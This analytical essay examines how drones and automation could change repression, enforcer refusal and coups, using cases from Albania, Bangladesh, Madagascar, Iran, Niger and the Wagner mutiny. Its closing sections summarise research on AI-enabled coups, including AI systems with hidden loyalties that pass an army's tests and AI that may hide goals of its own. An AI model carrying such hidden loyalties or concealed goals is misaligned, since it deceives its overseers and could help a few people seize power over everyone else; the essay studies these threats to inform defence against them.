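A drone can drop gas into the middle of a square, behind the stone-throwers who keep the police at a distance, while its pilot stands well out of range. But in Tirana, officers still reloaded the drones, operated the water cannon and held the streets around the government buildings. They arrested 12 people. Hospitals treated 61 people, and one protester was in a critical condition, according to OBCT's *Protests in Albania, Tirana is burning* (2026). The drones may have helped clear the square, but protesters marched on the government building again the next day.

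The technique was new to Albania, but Israeli forces had already used it in 2018, when they dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza fence. They also stationed soldiers with rifles along the fence.

Istanbul's police have used drones against a much smaller offence, public drinking. In August 2026 one flew along an avenue in the Fatih district with its siren lights flashing while a loudspeaker announced, "This is a police drone, drinking alcohol in this area is prohibited," and told people to leave at once. Police used another to threaten drinkers on the Üsküdar waterfront with legal action, according to Bianet's *'This is a police drone'* (2026). The drones also have spotlights and thermal cameras, and can track vehicles automatically.

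A loudspeaker drone can replace a patrol if people expect consequences for ignoring it. In Istanbul, those are a fine or a visit from officers. A camera drone could supply the evidence for a fine without any visit, if software can match the offender's face to an identity record and the state can take the money from a bank account. This is an important exception to the rule that drones can inflict only extreme punishments, because the drone records the offence and the state imposes an ordinary penalty. The method works only on people who have an identity record and something to lose, and a domestic ruler is far more likely than an occupier to govern such people.

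In Iran, armed men did the same job as the Istanbul drones. Human Rights Watch verified videos of security forces patrolling cities after the massacres and ordering people through megaphones to stay indoors. Some of their trucks carried heavy machine guns. Armed drones with loudspeakers could take over much of this work. The men at the checkpoints would be harder to replace, because they stopped cars and searched passengers' phones.

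Israel has automated parts of its checkpoints in the occupied West Bank. In 2022 the army mounted remotely controlled launchers at a checkpoint in Hebron and on a guard tower over al-Aroub refugee camp. They could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helped the operators track a target, but soldiers chose when to fire. The launchers kept the soldiers away from stones and petrol bombs. Soldiers still patrolled, raided houses and made arrests in both places, and the army had thousands of troops elsewhere in the territory.

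Amnesty International reported in 2023 that cameras at some Hebron checkpoints compare each Palestinian's face with a database and show soldiers whether to let the person through. A turnstile can then stop someone without hurting them, which no drone can do, but it can only keep the person out. If the army wants to arrest someone the cameras have recognised, soldiers have to come out and do it.

### Holding people

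Machines are better at guarding prisoners than at arresting people, because a prison has walls and its staff know who everyone inside is. A guard in a control room can already open and close hundreds of doors and watch corridors on a screen, while software looks for fights or escapes.

But guarding prisoners takes far more people than arresting them. A post staffed day and night needs about five guards, because a week has 168 hours and a guard works around 40 of them, less holidays and sickness. A prison with one such post for every 20 prisoners therefore needs about one guard for every four. At that ratio, Belarus's 1,227 political prisoners would need about 300 guards. If Iran had held all 53,552 people at once, it would have needed more than 13,000 guards, about four times as many people as the arrest teams. The real number was probably lower, because the police released some people quickly.

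A cruel government can manage with fewer guards by neglecting its prisoners. Iranian prisons denied medical care to protesters with broken ribs and pellet wounds. Euronews reports that UN experts have raised concerns about prisoners in Belarus who died after allegedly being isolated and denied care. But a ruler who lets prisoners die has fewer to trade. Machines could reduce the need for guards further by delivering food through a hatch, with nobody on the corridor. They would help less with the work that made prisoners valuable, because interrogators still had to question them and force them to confess on camera.

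Electronic ankle tags would reduce the need for guards more than automated prisons would. Courts in many countries use tags to confine people to their homes, where they feed themselves and their families look after them when they are sick. When someone cuts off a tag today, police have to go and look for them. A ruler with armed drones could send one instead, at least while the person was still nearby and outdoors. People who obeyed it would be under arrest without any officer having touched them. This may be the most plausible way for drones to replace prison guards, although it would work much better on prisoners with homes and families than on those prepared to go into hiding.

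### Robots that could take hold of people

No police force has publicly shown a robot that can overpower and handcuff somebody who resists. The machines that come closest entangle or stun people. In late 2024 police in the Chinese city of Wenzhou patrolled with a ball-shaped robot that could reportedly fire nets. Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, announced a Taser-armed drone in 2022, then paused the project within days as most of its ethics board resigned. Officers still have to arrive before the suspect gets free of the net or recovers from the shock.

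Restraining someone is hard for a machine because the person fights back and the machine must not kill them. It has to hold on to a twisting arm without breaking it, notice if the prisoner cannot breathe, and do both on stairs or in a bathroom. Factory robots face none of these problems. Several robots working together might solve some of them, and a ruler who tolerated injuries would need much less careful machines than a police force answerable to a court.

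Robots that could arrest people would matter more to a ruler than better explosive drones. They could use force on someone who had only refused to pay a fine or open a shop. They could also pull individuals out of a crowd or seize a wounded protester at home, so the ruler could take prisoners without officers. He could also tolerate much worse identification software, because a mistake would no longer kill anyone.

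Remote control would keep a person in charge of each arrest. But that person would be at a screen, possibly in another city, and with a supervisor watching would find it harder to let someone escape.

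## How many people a ruler would still need

An officer who makes arrests by remote control can still refuse to make them. How much a ruler would gain from needing fewer such officers depends on how often enforcers refuse orders and whether their refusal causes rulers to lose power.

### When enforcers refuse

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth, covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which tried to bring down a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. The study counted security forces as defecting only if there was a large-scale breakdown in carrying out orders. When they defected, the odds of success for a nonviolent campaign were about 46 times as high. The study found no reliable effect for violent campaigns.

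Odds are the number of successes for each failure, so the figure does not mean that a campaign's chances rose 46-fold. It is so large because security forces hardly ever defected in the nonviolent campaigns that failed, though they also stayed obedient in nearly half of those that succeeded. In many of the European revolutions of 1989, officials and other civilians abandoned the government while the security forces did not, and obedient machines would not protect a ruler from losing those civilians.

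It is also unclear whether soldiers' refusal to obey brings rulers down or whether soldiers desert rulers who are already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded what happened in the year each campaign peaked, but not the order of events, and they say that this design cannot establish causes. Replacing soldiers with machines could save a ruler if refusal causes the fall, but would only delay it if the ruler was already losing. The data also leave out movements that a government crushed at the start, and enforcers probably obeyed most readily in those cases.

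Indonesia lost East Timor even though its troops obeyed orders, and their obedience in a 1991 massacre did it more harm than a refusal would have done. By 1980 the Indonesian army had destroyed most of the armed resistance, and nearly a third of East Timor's population had died. In November 1991 troops following orders fired on a funeral procession in Dili, the capital, and killed more than 200 people. A British film-maker recorded the shooting, and the broadcast turned foreign opinion against Indonesia. The next year the US Congress cut funding for training Indonesian officers. After President Suharto fell in 1998, his successor allowed a referendum, and almost 80 per cent of voters chose independence.

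### Bangladesh in 2024

In Bangladesh refusal mattered more directly. In July 2024 students protested against a rule that reserved 30 per cent of government jobs for descendants of veterans of the war of independence. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's government used police, paramilitaries and armed party supporters against them. As many as 1,400 people may have died, most of them shot, according to the UN human rights office's report *Human Rights Violations and Abuses related to the Protests* (2025). The crowds kept growing. On 20 July Hasina imposed a curfew and sent in the army.

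On 3 August junior officers told the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, at a large meeting that they did not want to shoot protesters. At least 91 people died in clashes the next day, and Hasina imposed another curfew. That evening Zaman and his generals decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce it, according to two serving officers cited in *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024). The article also cites an Indian official who said that Zaman then informed Hasina's office. On 5 August tens of thousands of people marched into central Dhaka. Police shot and killed many of them, but the army and the border guards largely let the marchers pass. Hasina fled to India.

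Hasina's government had drones, and in November 2025 a Bangladeshi tribunal found that she had ordered the security forces to use them to locate protesters, and that helicopters and lethal weapons were then used, according to Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina ordered use of drones, helicopter, lethal weapons to kill*. The evidence included recordings of her phone calls and testimony from her former police chief, who was a co-defendant. He was sentenced to five years in prison and Hasina to death. Human Rights Watch's *Hasina Found Guilty of Crimes Against Humanity* (2025) criticises the trial because the defendants could not fully question witnesses or choose their own lawyers. The finding about drones is still plausible, since many police forces use them to watch crowds.

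Hasina could find the protesters and had police who would shoot them, but she lacked enough people to keep a whole city indoors. It is hard to know whether armed drones would have kept people indoors without the army. Weeks of shooting had only brought more people out, although in Iran even heavier shooting cleared the streets. Drones would more certainly have removed the need for soldiers to protect the police. According to OHCHR, soldiers had shielded the police, who could then fire without fear of a counter-attack, whereas a drone crew can fire from several kilometres away.

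### Madagascar in 2025

Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina, lost power because a unit that does little fighting turned against him. Young people had been protesting since 25 September 2025, and the gendarmerie, a police force with military status, was accused of killing several of them. On 11 October officers of CAPSAT, a corps of administrative and technical staff, joined the protesters. They urged the rest of the security forces to refuse orders to shoot, then announced that the whole army would take its orders from them (AFP, *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway*, 2025). Rajoelina left the country on a French military aircraft the next day.

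A ruler who replaced every rifleman with a drone would still need a department like Madagascar's CAPSAT, which manages the army's personnel, supplies and technical services, according to DW's *Why is the CAPSAT army unit so influential?* (2025), and also pays the soldiers. Rajoelina knew CAPSAT was dangerous, because its support had brought him to power in 2009. He had placed loyalists in other units to prevent a repeat, but CAPSAT stayed outside his control.

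### Iran, where enforcers obeyed

Iran's enforcers obeyed during the protests of December 2025 and January 2026, even though many of them were conscripts. Commentators had doubted that the government would survive, but by early February it seemed to be back in control, according to Good Authority's *Why Iran's conscript army didn't side with protesters* (2026). In January, RUSI's *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?* noted few credible signs that senior commanders were defecting and little evidence that the government had needed to rely heavily on its elite units. Enforcers kept obeying even though about 500 members of the security forces died, an estimate that Strachota's *Brutal suppression of protests in Iran* (2026) considers moderate.

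*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, by the political scientist Jack Paine, offers an explanation that fits all three countries. An army can be disloyal by overthrowing the ruler or by failing to defend the ruler against an uprising. A competent army often survives a change of government intact, so it has little reason to save the old one. It will fight for a ruler only if the opposition threatens everyone at the top. Bangladesh's army could expect to outlast Hasina, and did. Iran's Revolutionary Guards exist to defend the Islamic Republic, and their commanders could lose their careers, property and perhaps their lives if it fell.

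Rulers must also pay for that obedience. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post lists the separate forces Iran's rulers use, including the Guards, the Basij militia, the police, the regular army and conscripts, and raises the question of what will happen when they can no longer afford the loyalty of all of them. Machines would help such a ruler mostly by saving money and lives, since the enforcers already obey. The political gain would be greatest for rulers like Hasina, whose troops have little to lose if the government falls.

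### What remote control changes

A reader commenting on Heather Roff's article in Duck of Minerva thought remote-controlled riot robots would let a regime survive with fewer loyal people. The reader argued that the ruler could have fewer operators and keep a digital record of everything they did. Operators would not have to be willing to risk their lives, and they could work in a few buildings, where a handful of armed loyalists could control many unarmed operators.

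Suppose a ruler wants 200 small drones over a city at all times. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, so with one pilot per drone the ruler needs 1,000 pilots. If the drones fly themselves and one operator supervises 50 of them, 20 operators are enough. These ratios are invented, but a reduction in staff is realistic, because the software that would allow it is already taking over parts of a pilot's job in Ukraine.

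The reader also expected robots to make protests easier to suppress without creating martyrs. Police shoot partly to protect themselves, but a robot's operator is not in danger, so police could keep using gas or loudspeakers for longer. This could prevent soldiers from refusing orders, as well as prevent public outrage. A retired Bangladeshi general told Reuters that soldiers in the streets had become uneasy because of what they saw. They might have stayed obedient if they had seen fewer deaths.

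Putting operators in one place has drawbacks for a ruler. Operators can find out that their colleagues share their doubts, as Bangladesh's junior officers could when they objected at a meeting. A building full of pilots is also an obvious target for a rebel drone or a hostile crowd.

Records can work against the ruler too. A log that shows who disobeyed also shows who fired, when and at whom, and a later government could use it in court. An operator who thinks the ruler may fall has a reason to refuse that a rifleman in a smoke-filled street lacks. The ruler can promise to erase the logs, but erasing them would remove the means of checking on the operators.

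### Does distance make refusal rarer?

In his 2012 article for Human Rights Watch, Tom Malinowski attributed the limits on soldiers' obedience to morality, empathy, revulsion, loyalty to their community and fear of punishment. Operating a drone from a distance should weaken revulsion and perhaps empathy, but it doesn't change which community the operator belongs to, and an operator in the capital may have a sister in the crowd on the screen.

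The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s suggest that obedience depends heavily on distance. He told volunteers to give a man what appeared to be increasingly strong electric shocks. About 65 per cent went up to the highest voltage when the man was in another room, 40 per cent when he sat in the same room, and 30 per cent when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate that delivered the shocks. When the experimenter left and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth went that far. A drone operator in a supervised control room is far from the victim and close to the person giving the orders, and both of these made Milgram's volunteers more obedient. But some of the volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake, and none of them had to live among the victim's relatives afterwards.

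Even from far away, drone crews may watch a man for hours before they kill him, then see what the explosion did. *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in the United States Air Force* (Otto and Webber, 2013) compared 709 drone pilots with more than 5,000 pilots of crewed aircraft. The two groups were about equally likely to receive a mental health diagnosis after adjusting for differences such as age and length of service. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 1,084 operators. About 4 per cent reported serious symptoms, a lower share than most studies find among soldiers returning from ground combat.

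The work therefore seems bearable for most crews, which makes widespread refusal less likely. However, neither study measured refusal, and American crews fire on foreigners in distant countries. The Russian crews who hunt civilians in Kherson are stronger evidence that people will kill the defenceless by video, but they too are attacking an enemy population, whereas a ruler at home would be asking operators to fire on their own people.

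People in desk jobs do sometimes refuse. In September 2014, 43 veterans of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, announced they would no longer take part in actions against Palestinians. They objected, among other things, to collecting private details that the security services could use to pressure innocent people into becoming informers. They were a tiny part of a very large unit, which continued its work.

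Quitting is easier than refusing an order. In 2015 the US Air Force was losing about 240 drone pilots a year, largely because of overwork, and training about 180. A dictator can forbid resignations, but an unwilling pilot can still quietly avoid an attack by reporting a fault or losing sight of the target. Commanders could detect some of this from logs. Distance from the target probably makes open refusal rarer, but how much rarer is unknown.

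### Why a small force is easier to trust

Suppose each operator has a 60 per cent chance of obeying an order to fire on a crowd, and the task needs at least 70 per cent of the operators. If the ruler has 1,000 operators, about 600 will obey, give or take 30, so the chance of reaching 700 is less than one in a billion. With 20 operators, the chance of reaching the required 14 is about 25 per cent, because the share who obey varies more in a small group.

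A ruler gains much more from being able to choose who carries out the order. Finding 700 reliable people is hard, but almost any ruler can hope to find 20 in a force of 1,000. If each of the 20 has a 95 per cent chance of obeying, the order almost always succeeds.

A small force can also be fragile. If each of the 20 does a job that nobody else can do, all of them must obey. Unscreened operators, who each have a 60 per cent chance of obeying, would all do so only about 0.004 per cent of the time. Even 20 people who are 95 per cent reliable would all obey only about a third of the time. Spare crews solve most of this problem. With 40 interchangeable, unscreened operators for 20 posts, enough will obey 93 per cent of the time.

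| Operators | Chance that each obeys | Number the task needs | Chance that enough obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, unscreened | 60% | 700 | Less than one in a billion |
| 20, unscreened | 60% | 14 | 25% |
| 20 known loyalists | 95% | 14 | More than 99.9% |
| 20, unscreened, all indispensable | 60% | 20 | 0.004% |
| 20 known loyalists, all indispensable | 95% | 20 | 36% |
| 40, unscreened and interchangeable | 60% | 20 | 93% |

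These figures assume that each operator decides independently, which is seldom true of people who work together. Suppose instead that each operator has a 90 per cent chance of obeying on half of all occasions, when the mood is good, and a 30 per cent chance on the other half, perhaps after a massacre. The average is still 60 per cent, but a force of 1,000 operators would now carry out the order about half the time, and so would a force of 20. When everyone's loyalty rises and falls together, a ruler gains almost nothing from a smaller force unless its members are also more loyal than the rest.

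So the advantage of a small force lies mostly in screening, and rulers are often bad judges of loyalty. General Zaman was related to Hasina by marriage. allAfrica's *Refondation* (2026) reports that Colonel Michael Randrianirina, the CAPSAT commander who took over from Rajoelina, announced after a year in office that some of his own close collaborators were plotting to overthrow him. He gave no names, and a ruler may invent a plot to justify a purge, but if the plot was real, choosing his own people had not protected him.

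Remote control could make it easier to screen operators for obedience. An operator who sees a crowd only on a screen may not be able to tell whether it is real, recorded or computer-generated. A commander could order operators to fire on a fake crowd and move those who hesitated to other work. Milgram's volunteers were in much the same position, since the man they thought they were hurting was an actor. Operators would eventually hear about the tests, and some might then fire on real people, thinking it was another test.

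A democracy could use the same arithmetic to prevent abuse. The reader who commented on Roff's article thought cryptography might help keep automated forces under civilian control. One way would be to build weapons that accept an order only after, say, five officials have each entered a secret key. If each official independently has a 60 per cent chance of approving an order, it gets through about 8 per cent of the time. If the chance is 99 per cent, it gets through about 95 per cent of the time. This works only as long as the leader can't choose the officials.

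### The people who remain

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Machiavelli warned princes that a capable mercenary captain would pursue his own greatness and an incapable one would ruin them. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to a count cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015).

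McMahon and Slantchev nevertheless think the usual account of the dilemma is wrong. On that account, a ruler who faces a serious enemy has to strengthen the army and so runs a greater risk of a coup. In their mathematical model, a general decides whether to stay loyal, but whoever holds power afterwards must still defeat the enemy, so a general who seizes power also takes on the threat.

Let *b* be the value to the general of life under the ruler, on a scale where 1 means ruling himself and 0 means death or prison. Let *s* be the chance that his coup succeeds, *w* the chance of defeating the enemy, and *c* what he loses by attempting a coup. Loyalty is worth *b* × *w* to him, and a coup is worth *s* × *w* − *c*. Suppose *b* is 0.5, *s* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.1. If the enemy is weak and *w* is 0.8, loyalty is worth 0.40 and a coup 0.54, so he rebels. If the enemy is strong and *w* is 0.2, loyalty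 is worth 0.10 and a coup 0.06, so he stays loyal.

A ruler who knows how serious the enemy threat is can always keep the general loyal by rewarding him and limiting his resources, though the army may fight less well as a result. But if the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does, the ruler may overestimate the enemy and give the general enough soldiers and weapons to make a coup worthwhile.

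In this model, a ruler who builds a drone force to control unarmed people could be overthrown by its commander, who has little to fear from taking over because the enemy is weak. The ruler can pay the commander more or give him fewer drones, but a smaller fleet will be less useful in an uprising. Drones might also ease the problem, because a ruler with live video from the whole country would depend less on a general's account of the threat. That advantage disappears if the people who run the video system decide what the ruler sees.

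Replacing enforcers with a few operators also gives each operator more power. In the imaginary city, a disloyal operator who supervises 50 drones could attack the palace with them, while a pilot who flies one drone could do only limited damage before the others stopped him. If each operator has a 1 per cent chance of changing sides or selling access to an enemy in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 18 per cent among 20 operators and 33 per cent among 40. The spare crews that protect the ruler against refusal therefore increase the risk of betrayal. A force of 1,000 pilots would almost certainly include a traitor, but he could do much less damage with one drone.

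Rulers have traditionally dealt with this by keeping rival forces that watch each other, as Iran does. A ruler could do the same with two drone fleets that have separate crews, bases and software and cannot disable each other. That would cost more and require a larger number of loyal people. Operators who know they are hard to replace can also ask for more money, and Roff's ruler, who hoped to stop buying support, would have to pay them.

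### Builders, repairers and suppliers

Large military drones still need many people behind each aircraft. The US Air Force has said that keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, compared with fewer than 100 for a single F-16 fighter mission, although the F-16 stays up for only a few hours.

Each small drone needs much less attention, but the fleet would be large. With three quadcopters for each one in the air, the ruler's city would need 600 drones making 9,600 flights a day. If one technician could look after 20 drones on each shift, the fleet would need 30 technicians at a time and about 150 altogether, more than seven times as many as the 20 operators. Docks that recharge drones automatically would cut this number, but people would still have to replace worn motors and investigate crashes.

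As Berkowitz argued, technicians can justify their jobs more easily than people who kill. But if they quietly stop repairing things, it is hard to tell this from a shortage of parts. Technicians also have less reason than a secret policeman to fear a change of government. Paine's argument about competent armies applies even more strongly to a good radio engineer, whom any government would want to employ. CAPSAT shows how much power support staff can have when they act together.

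Programmers and system administrators are fewer, and each can do more damage. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, gave journalists a large number of secret files from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Two months after the first stories appeared, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said it would cut about 90 per cent of its roughly 1,000 system administrators and automate their work. A ruler worried about loyalty could do the same, and AI that can write and test software would help. The few remaining administrators would then have access to everything, and if an AI did all their work, the ruler would still face the question of whom it obeys.

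A ruler could not force technicians to work by threatening them with the drones they maintain, because they could disable those drones first. A second team would have to run the drones that guard them. A small group of loyalists might start with a few drones they could maintain themselves, use those to control a larger workforce, and use that workforce's drones to control a still larger one. But at each stage, the guarded workers would service more weapons than their guards had. The loyalists would keep control only until enough workers acted together or one of them left a hidden instruction in the software.

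A software fault, accidental or deliberate, could also stop every drone at once if they all run the same program. Soldiers usually desert one unit at a time, so a ruler has some warning and can send loyal troops to replace them. Using two versions of the software, written by different teams, would reduce the risk of all the drones failing together but require more programmers.

Some of the people a ruler would need live abroad. An American company blocked Russian troops from using Starlink in 2026, and the cheapest drone parts come from China. A ruler can imprison a technician's brother but has little power over a foreign supplier who stops sending chips.

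## Coups

A coup is over within hours or days, so plotters don't need their drones to last long, and in that time nobody has to collect taxes, run prisons or reopen shops. Using drones to make an area too dangerous to enter is a poor way to govern it, but it might keep troops loyal to the government out of a capital for one night.

### What makes a coup succeed

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others choose. He drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Officers can't easily tell whether a coup is winning, and choosing the wrong side is very dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains. Most therefore back the side they expect everyone else to back. The plotters try to make their victory look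 certain, traditionally by seizing the radio station and announcing that the senior generals are with them. If nobody contradicts them, officers start to join the coup and the claim begins to come true.

Whether an officer joins a coup depends heavily on whether he expects it to succeed. Suppose he would rather keep the old ruler. Let *d* be his loss from betraying the ruler, *L* his loss from ending up on the losing side, and *p* the chance he gives the coup. His expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L* + *d* if he joins and *p* × *L* if he stays loyal, so he joins if *p* is greater than ½ + *d*/(2*L*). If *L* is ten times *d*, he will join once he thinks the coup has more than a 55 per cent chance of success.

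A minority can win a coup. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson imagines plotters with a tenth of the army facing a majority that prefers the old leader. People in the majority may not know that most others agree with them, and asking around is risky when the plotters may soon be in power.

The strategist Edward Luttwak (2016) writes in *Coup d'État* that "coups rarely succeed if guns are much used". Speed matters more, because it keeps out of the fight both those waiting to see who wins and units that need time to assemble and travel. Unlike revolutionaries, plotters want to take over the army, the police and the tax offices intact. This is why a few hundred people can seize a state, though they need others to cooperate to run it. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that had to hand back power because so much of society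 was unhappy with it.

Attacking a ruler from a distance is a poor substitute for persuading the army. In August 1972 four Moroccan fighter jets fired on the airliner carrying King Hassan II, reportedly on the orders of his defence minister, according to Luttwak. The airliner landed safely. Jets then attacked it on the ground, killing eight people but not the king. Loyal troops arrested hundreds at the rebels' air base. A modern drone might have killed the king, but killing leaders does not guarantee that the plotters will take power. In Nigeria in January 1966, young officers killed the prime minister and the most powerful regional leader, but the army's senior officer took power instead.

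### Who gains from closing the roads

Keeping troops away from a capital is an old way to stop a coup. When General Lavr Kornilov sent soldiers towards Petrograd in 1917, Russian railway workers refused to run the trains, which did much to defeat him. Drones could similarly block troops travelling by road, and a kill zone would in some ways be easier to maintain than in Ukraine, because the crews would need supplies for a night instead of a year and the other side would have had no time to set up jammers.

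Drones would also be harder to use in a coup than in Ukraine. A pilot in Ukraine can usually tell friend from enemy by position, but in a coup both sides wear the same uniform and drive the same vehicles, and the roads are full of civilians. The railway workers stopped Kornilov's troops without killing them, whereas plotters using drones would have to kill some soldiers or threaten them very convincingly. Killing soldiers could push undecided units into the fight, which is what plotters most want to avoid.

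Area denial would most help whoever already holds the centre, because they can treat every approaching column as hostile, while a force outside needs its own reinforcements to get through. In July 2023 Niger's presidential guard, commanded by General Abdourahamane Tiani, detained President Mohamed Bazoum in his palace. The next day the army's command backed the coup, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly clash between the forces. Tiani didn't need drones, but a palace guard that had them could hold out longer against an army that did want to fight, so the unit closest to the ruler is the best placed to use drones in a coup.

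### Wagner's march on Moscow

The Wagner mutiny was a road march that hardly anyone tried to stop. On 24 June 2023 fighters from Wagner, a Russian mercenary company, took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without a battle, and a column of them drove up the motorway towards Moscow. Their leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, said he wanted to remove the heads of the armed forces, not the president. Vladimir Putin called it treason on television. That evening Prigozhin accepted a deal brokered by Alexander Lukashenko and turned back, by his own account about 200 km from the capital. He died in a plane crash two months later.

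Very few Russian units joined or fought Wagner. Several generals publicly sided with Putin, so Prigozhin never appeared to be winning, but most troops near his route did nothing. The main exceptions were aircrews who attacked the column. Wagner shot down several helicopters and a command aircraft, killing at least ten airmen.

Wagner's motorway column in June 2023 would have been an easy target for the drone crews of 2026, who could have attacked it from beyond the range of its missiles. Drones would have made it much safer for the few who were willing to defend the regime. But somebody would still have had to decide to fire on men whom many Russians regarded as heroes, and to get crews into place within hours. Wagner could have flown drones too. The advantage would have gone to whichever small group decided to act first, as Prigozhin's did.

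### Niger and Benin

Drones played a part in a coup attempt in Niger in August 2026. Soldiers attacked the presidential palace, the national television station and Airbase 101 in the capital, Niamey, according to Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026). State television said hundreds of disaffected soldiers took part. The mutineers disrupted broadcasts but never fully controlled the station, and they ended up holding out at the airbase.

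The presidential guard retook the base with help from Africa Corps, a Kremlin-controlled paramilitary force. One source in Reuters' *Niger, with Russia’s help, regains control of key airbase after soldiers mutiny* (2026) said the Russians had killed some mutineers with explosive drones. Another said at least one drone strike had helped force a surrender.

The 2026 mutiny in Niger had probably already failed when drones ended it. Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger?* (2026) reports that reinforcements from outside the capital either set out too late or were stopped on the way. It is unclear who stopped them or how, so Niger doesn't show that drones can close a road. The drones' main effect may have been to make the mutineers surrender sooner. In 2023, Tiani's side gathered support from senior officers over about 24 hours, but the quick surrender in 2026 left no time to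 win over undecided officers.

The Russians also had less reason than Nigerien soldiers to wait to see whom the rest of the army would back. Benin's government also relied on outsiders when soldiers tried to seize power in December 2025. SpaceWar reports that, according to President Patrice Talon, Nigeria carried out two air strikes at Benin's request against armoured vehicles the mutineers had taken. Talon also said no significant part of the army had joined the mutiny.

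Foreign drone crews can replace soldiers who refuse orders, but only while the crews' government wants to help the regime. In July 2023 France had armed drones at an airbase in Niamey and did not use them to save Niger's president, Mohamed Bazoum. General Abdourahamane Tiani, who overthrew him, now owes his position partly to Russia, so his winning coalition includes a member he can't dismiss.

The failed coup attempt in Niger could make another one less or more likely. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* presents a mathematical model in which officers who see a regime survive conclude that it is strong, and may then stay loyal however unhappy they are. The Russian drones give Niger's officers another reason to expect the next plot to fail. But Janes expects the risk of a coup to rise in the medium to long term, because the attempt has widened the split between the army and the government.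 The regime's safety may depend on whether Africa Corps stays.

### Coups without human supporters

Drones have so far made small armed groups more effective, but coups have still needed people. In April 2025 Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove that need, even in established democracies. They describe three dangers.

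The most obvious danger is AI that is openly loyal to one person. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that put his orders above the law. The second is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve the army or the government but secretly serves someone else, most likely the head of the company that built it. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The table compares the routes to power these dangers create with the technology of late 2026.

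| Route | What it needs | How close the war in Ukraine comes |
|---|---|---|
| One person commands the army's machines | Many weapons that work without pilots and obey that person | Closest. A few drones choose their own targets, but people launch, supply and repair them |
| The machines have a hidden loyalty | A developer who can hide it from the army's tests, and an army that relies on the developer's AI | Not close. Hundreds of companies make the drones, and most still have pilots |
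| Someone takes over the army's machines by hacking | Widespread autonomous weapons and much better hacking than the defenders can stop | Not close, though both sides interfere with each other's drones |
| Someone secretly builds a private force | AI and robots that design and make weapons with very few workers | Far beyond it |
| A conventional coup or a gradual takeover uses AI | Better advice, propaganda or surveillance than opponents have | Needs no drones |

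Davidson and his co-authors wrote that all three dangers depend on AI far more capable than the systems of the time. AI has improved quickly since then, which has narrowed the gap, but no army has replaced its soldiers with machines. The last danger, a president weakening courts and parliament, needs the least new technology because the president already has officials to carry out the plan and can use AI to do more with them.

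Cruder versions of the other routes would work with existing drones. A commander could choose a few loyal pilots, or an engineer could disable the drones of every unit but one. A commander who controlled an army's live map could also show other officers a false picture of who was winning. The radio station served the same purpose in Singh's coups, but the map could work better because officers trust it more than a stranger reading an announcement.

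### Objections to the Forethought report

Davidson and his co-authors argue that even a sensible army might let its robots obey one person, because heads of state often command the armed forces by law and a war scare could rush the decision. A coup also wouldn't require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have been enough in the past. Davidson told AXRP that 10 per cent of military AI systems being secretly loyal could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a crisis.

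The war in Ukraine suggests that haste can spread control of drones among many groups. Ukraine has been in a desperate hurry since 2022, and as a result it has hundreds of manufacturers and many units that choose their own equipment. A single dominant system is more likely if one AI becomes much better than the rest.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that other people could also use AI to defend themselves. Davidson answered that a president decides which software runs on the government's robots, and nobody else can install their own. An AI company with exclusive access to advanced AI would have a similar advantage, but only if it got far ahead of its competitors. Davidson and his co-authors expect one company to do so, but none had by late 2026.

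Filan suggested that a company executive who can hide a loyalty inside an AI should worry that the AI is also hiding goals of its own. Davidson thought the company could have private tests that the AI had never learned to pass, which might reassure the executive. But he agreed that an executive who took the danger seriously would hesitate to put such a system in charge of weapons. He also doubted that one general-purpose AI could easily gain control of the hundreds of specialised systems an army uses.

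A new ruler would also need a working country, as in Ghana. Forethought argues that AI could eventually replace the officials and workers who refuse to cooperate. The ruler would then no longer need his people, as in Noah Smith's scenario, but this would require far more automation than a coup. Plotters might therefore be able to use machines to seize a state years before they could use them to run it.

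Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent and called the figure "very made up". He thought autocracies such as China and Russia were at much greater risk because their leaders have already removed most of the obstacles.

### Do separate drone branches make coups easier?

In 2024 Ukraine became the first country to create a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Whether such a branch makes a coup easier depends on whether it is one more armed service or takes over the drones of all the others.

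Luttwak considers separate armed forces the most important protection against coups, because none of them has a monopoly of force. He cites South Korea, which merged the security services of its army, navy and air force in 1977, under American pressure to coordinate better against North Korean commandos. Two years later its president was assassinated, and the head of the merged service, General Chun Doo Hwan, seized power. Luttwak believes Chun could not have done it if three competing services had still existed.

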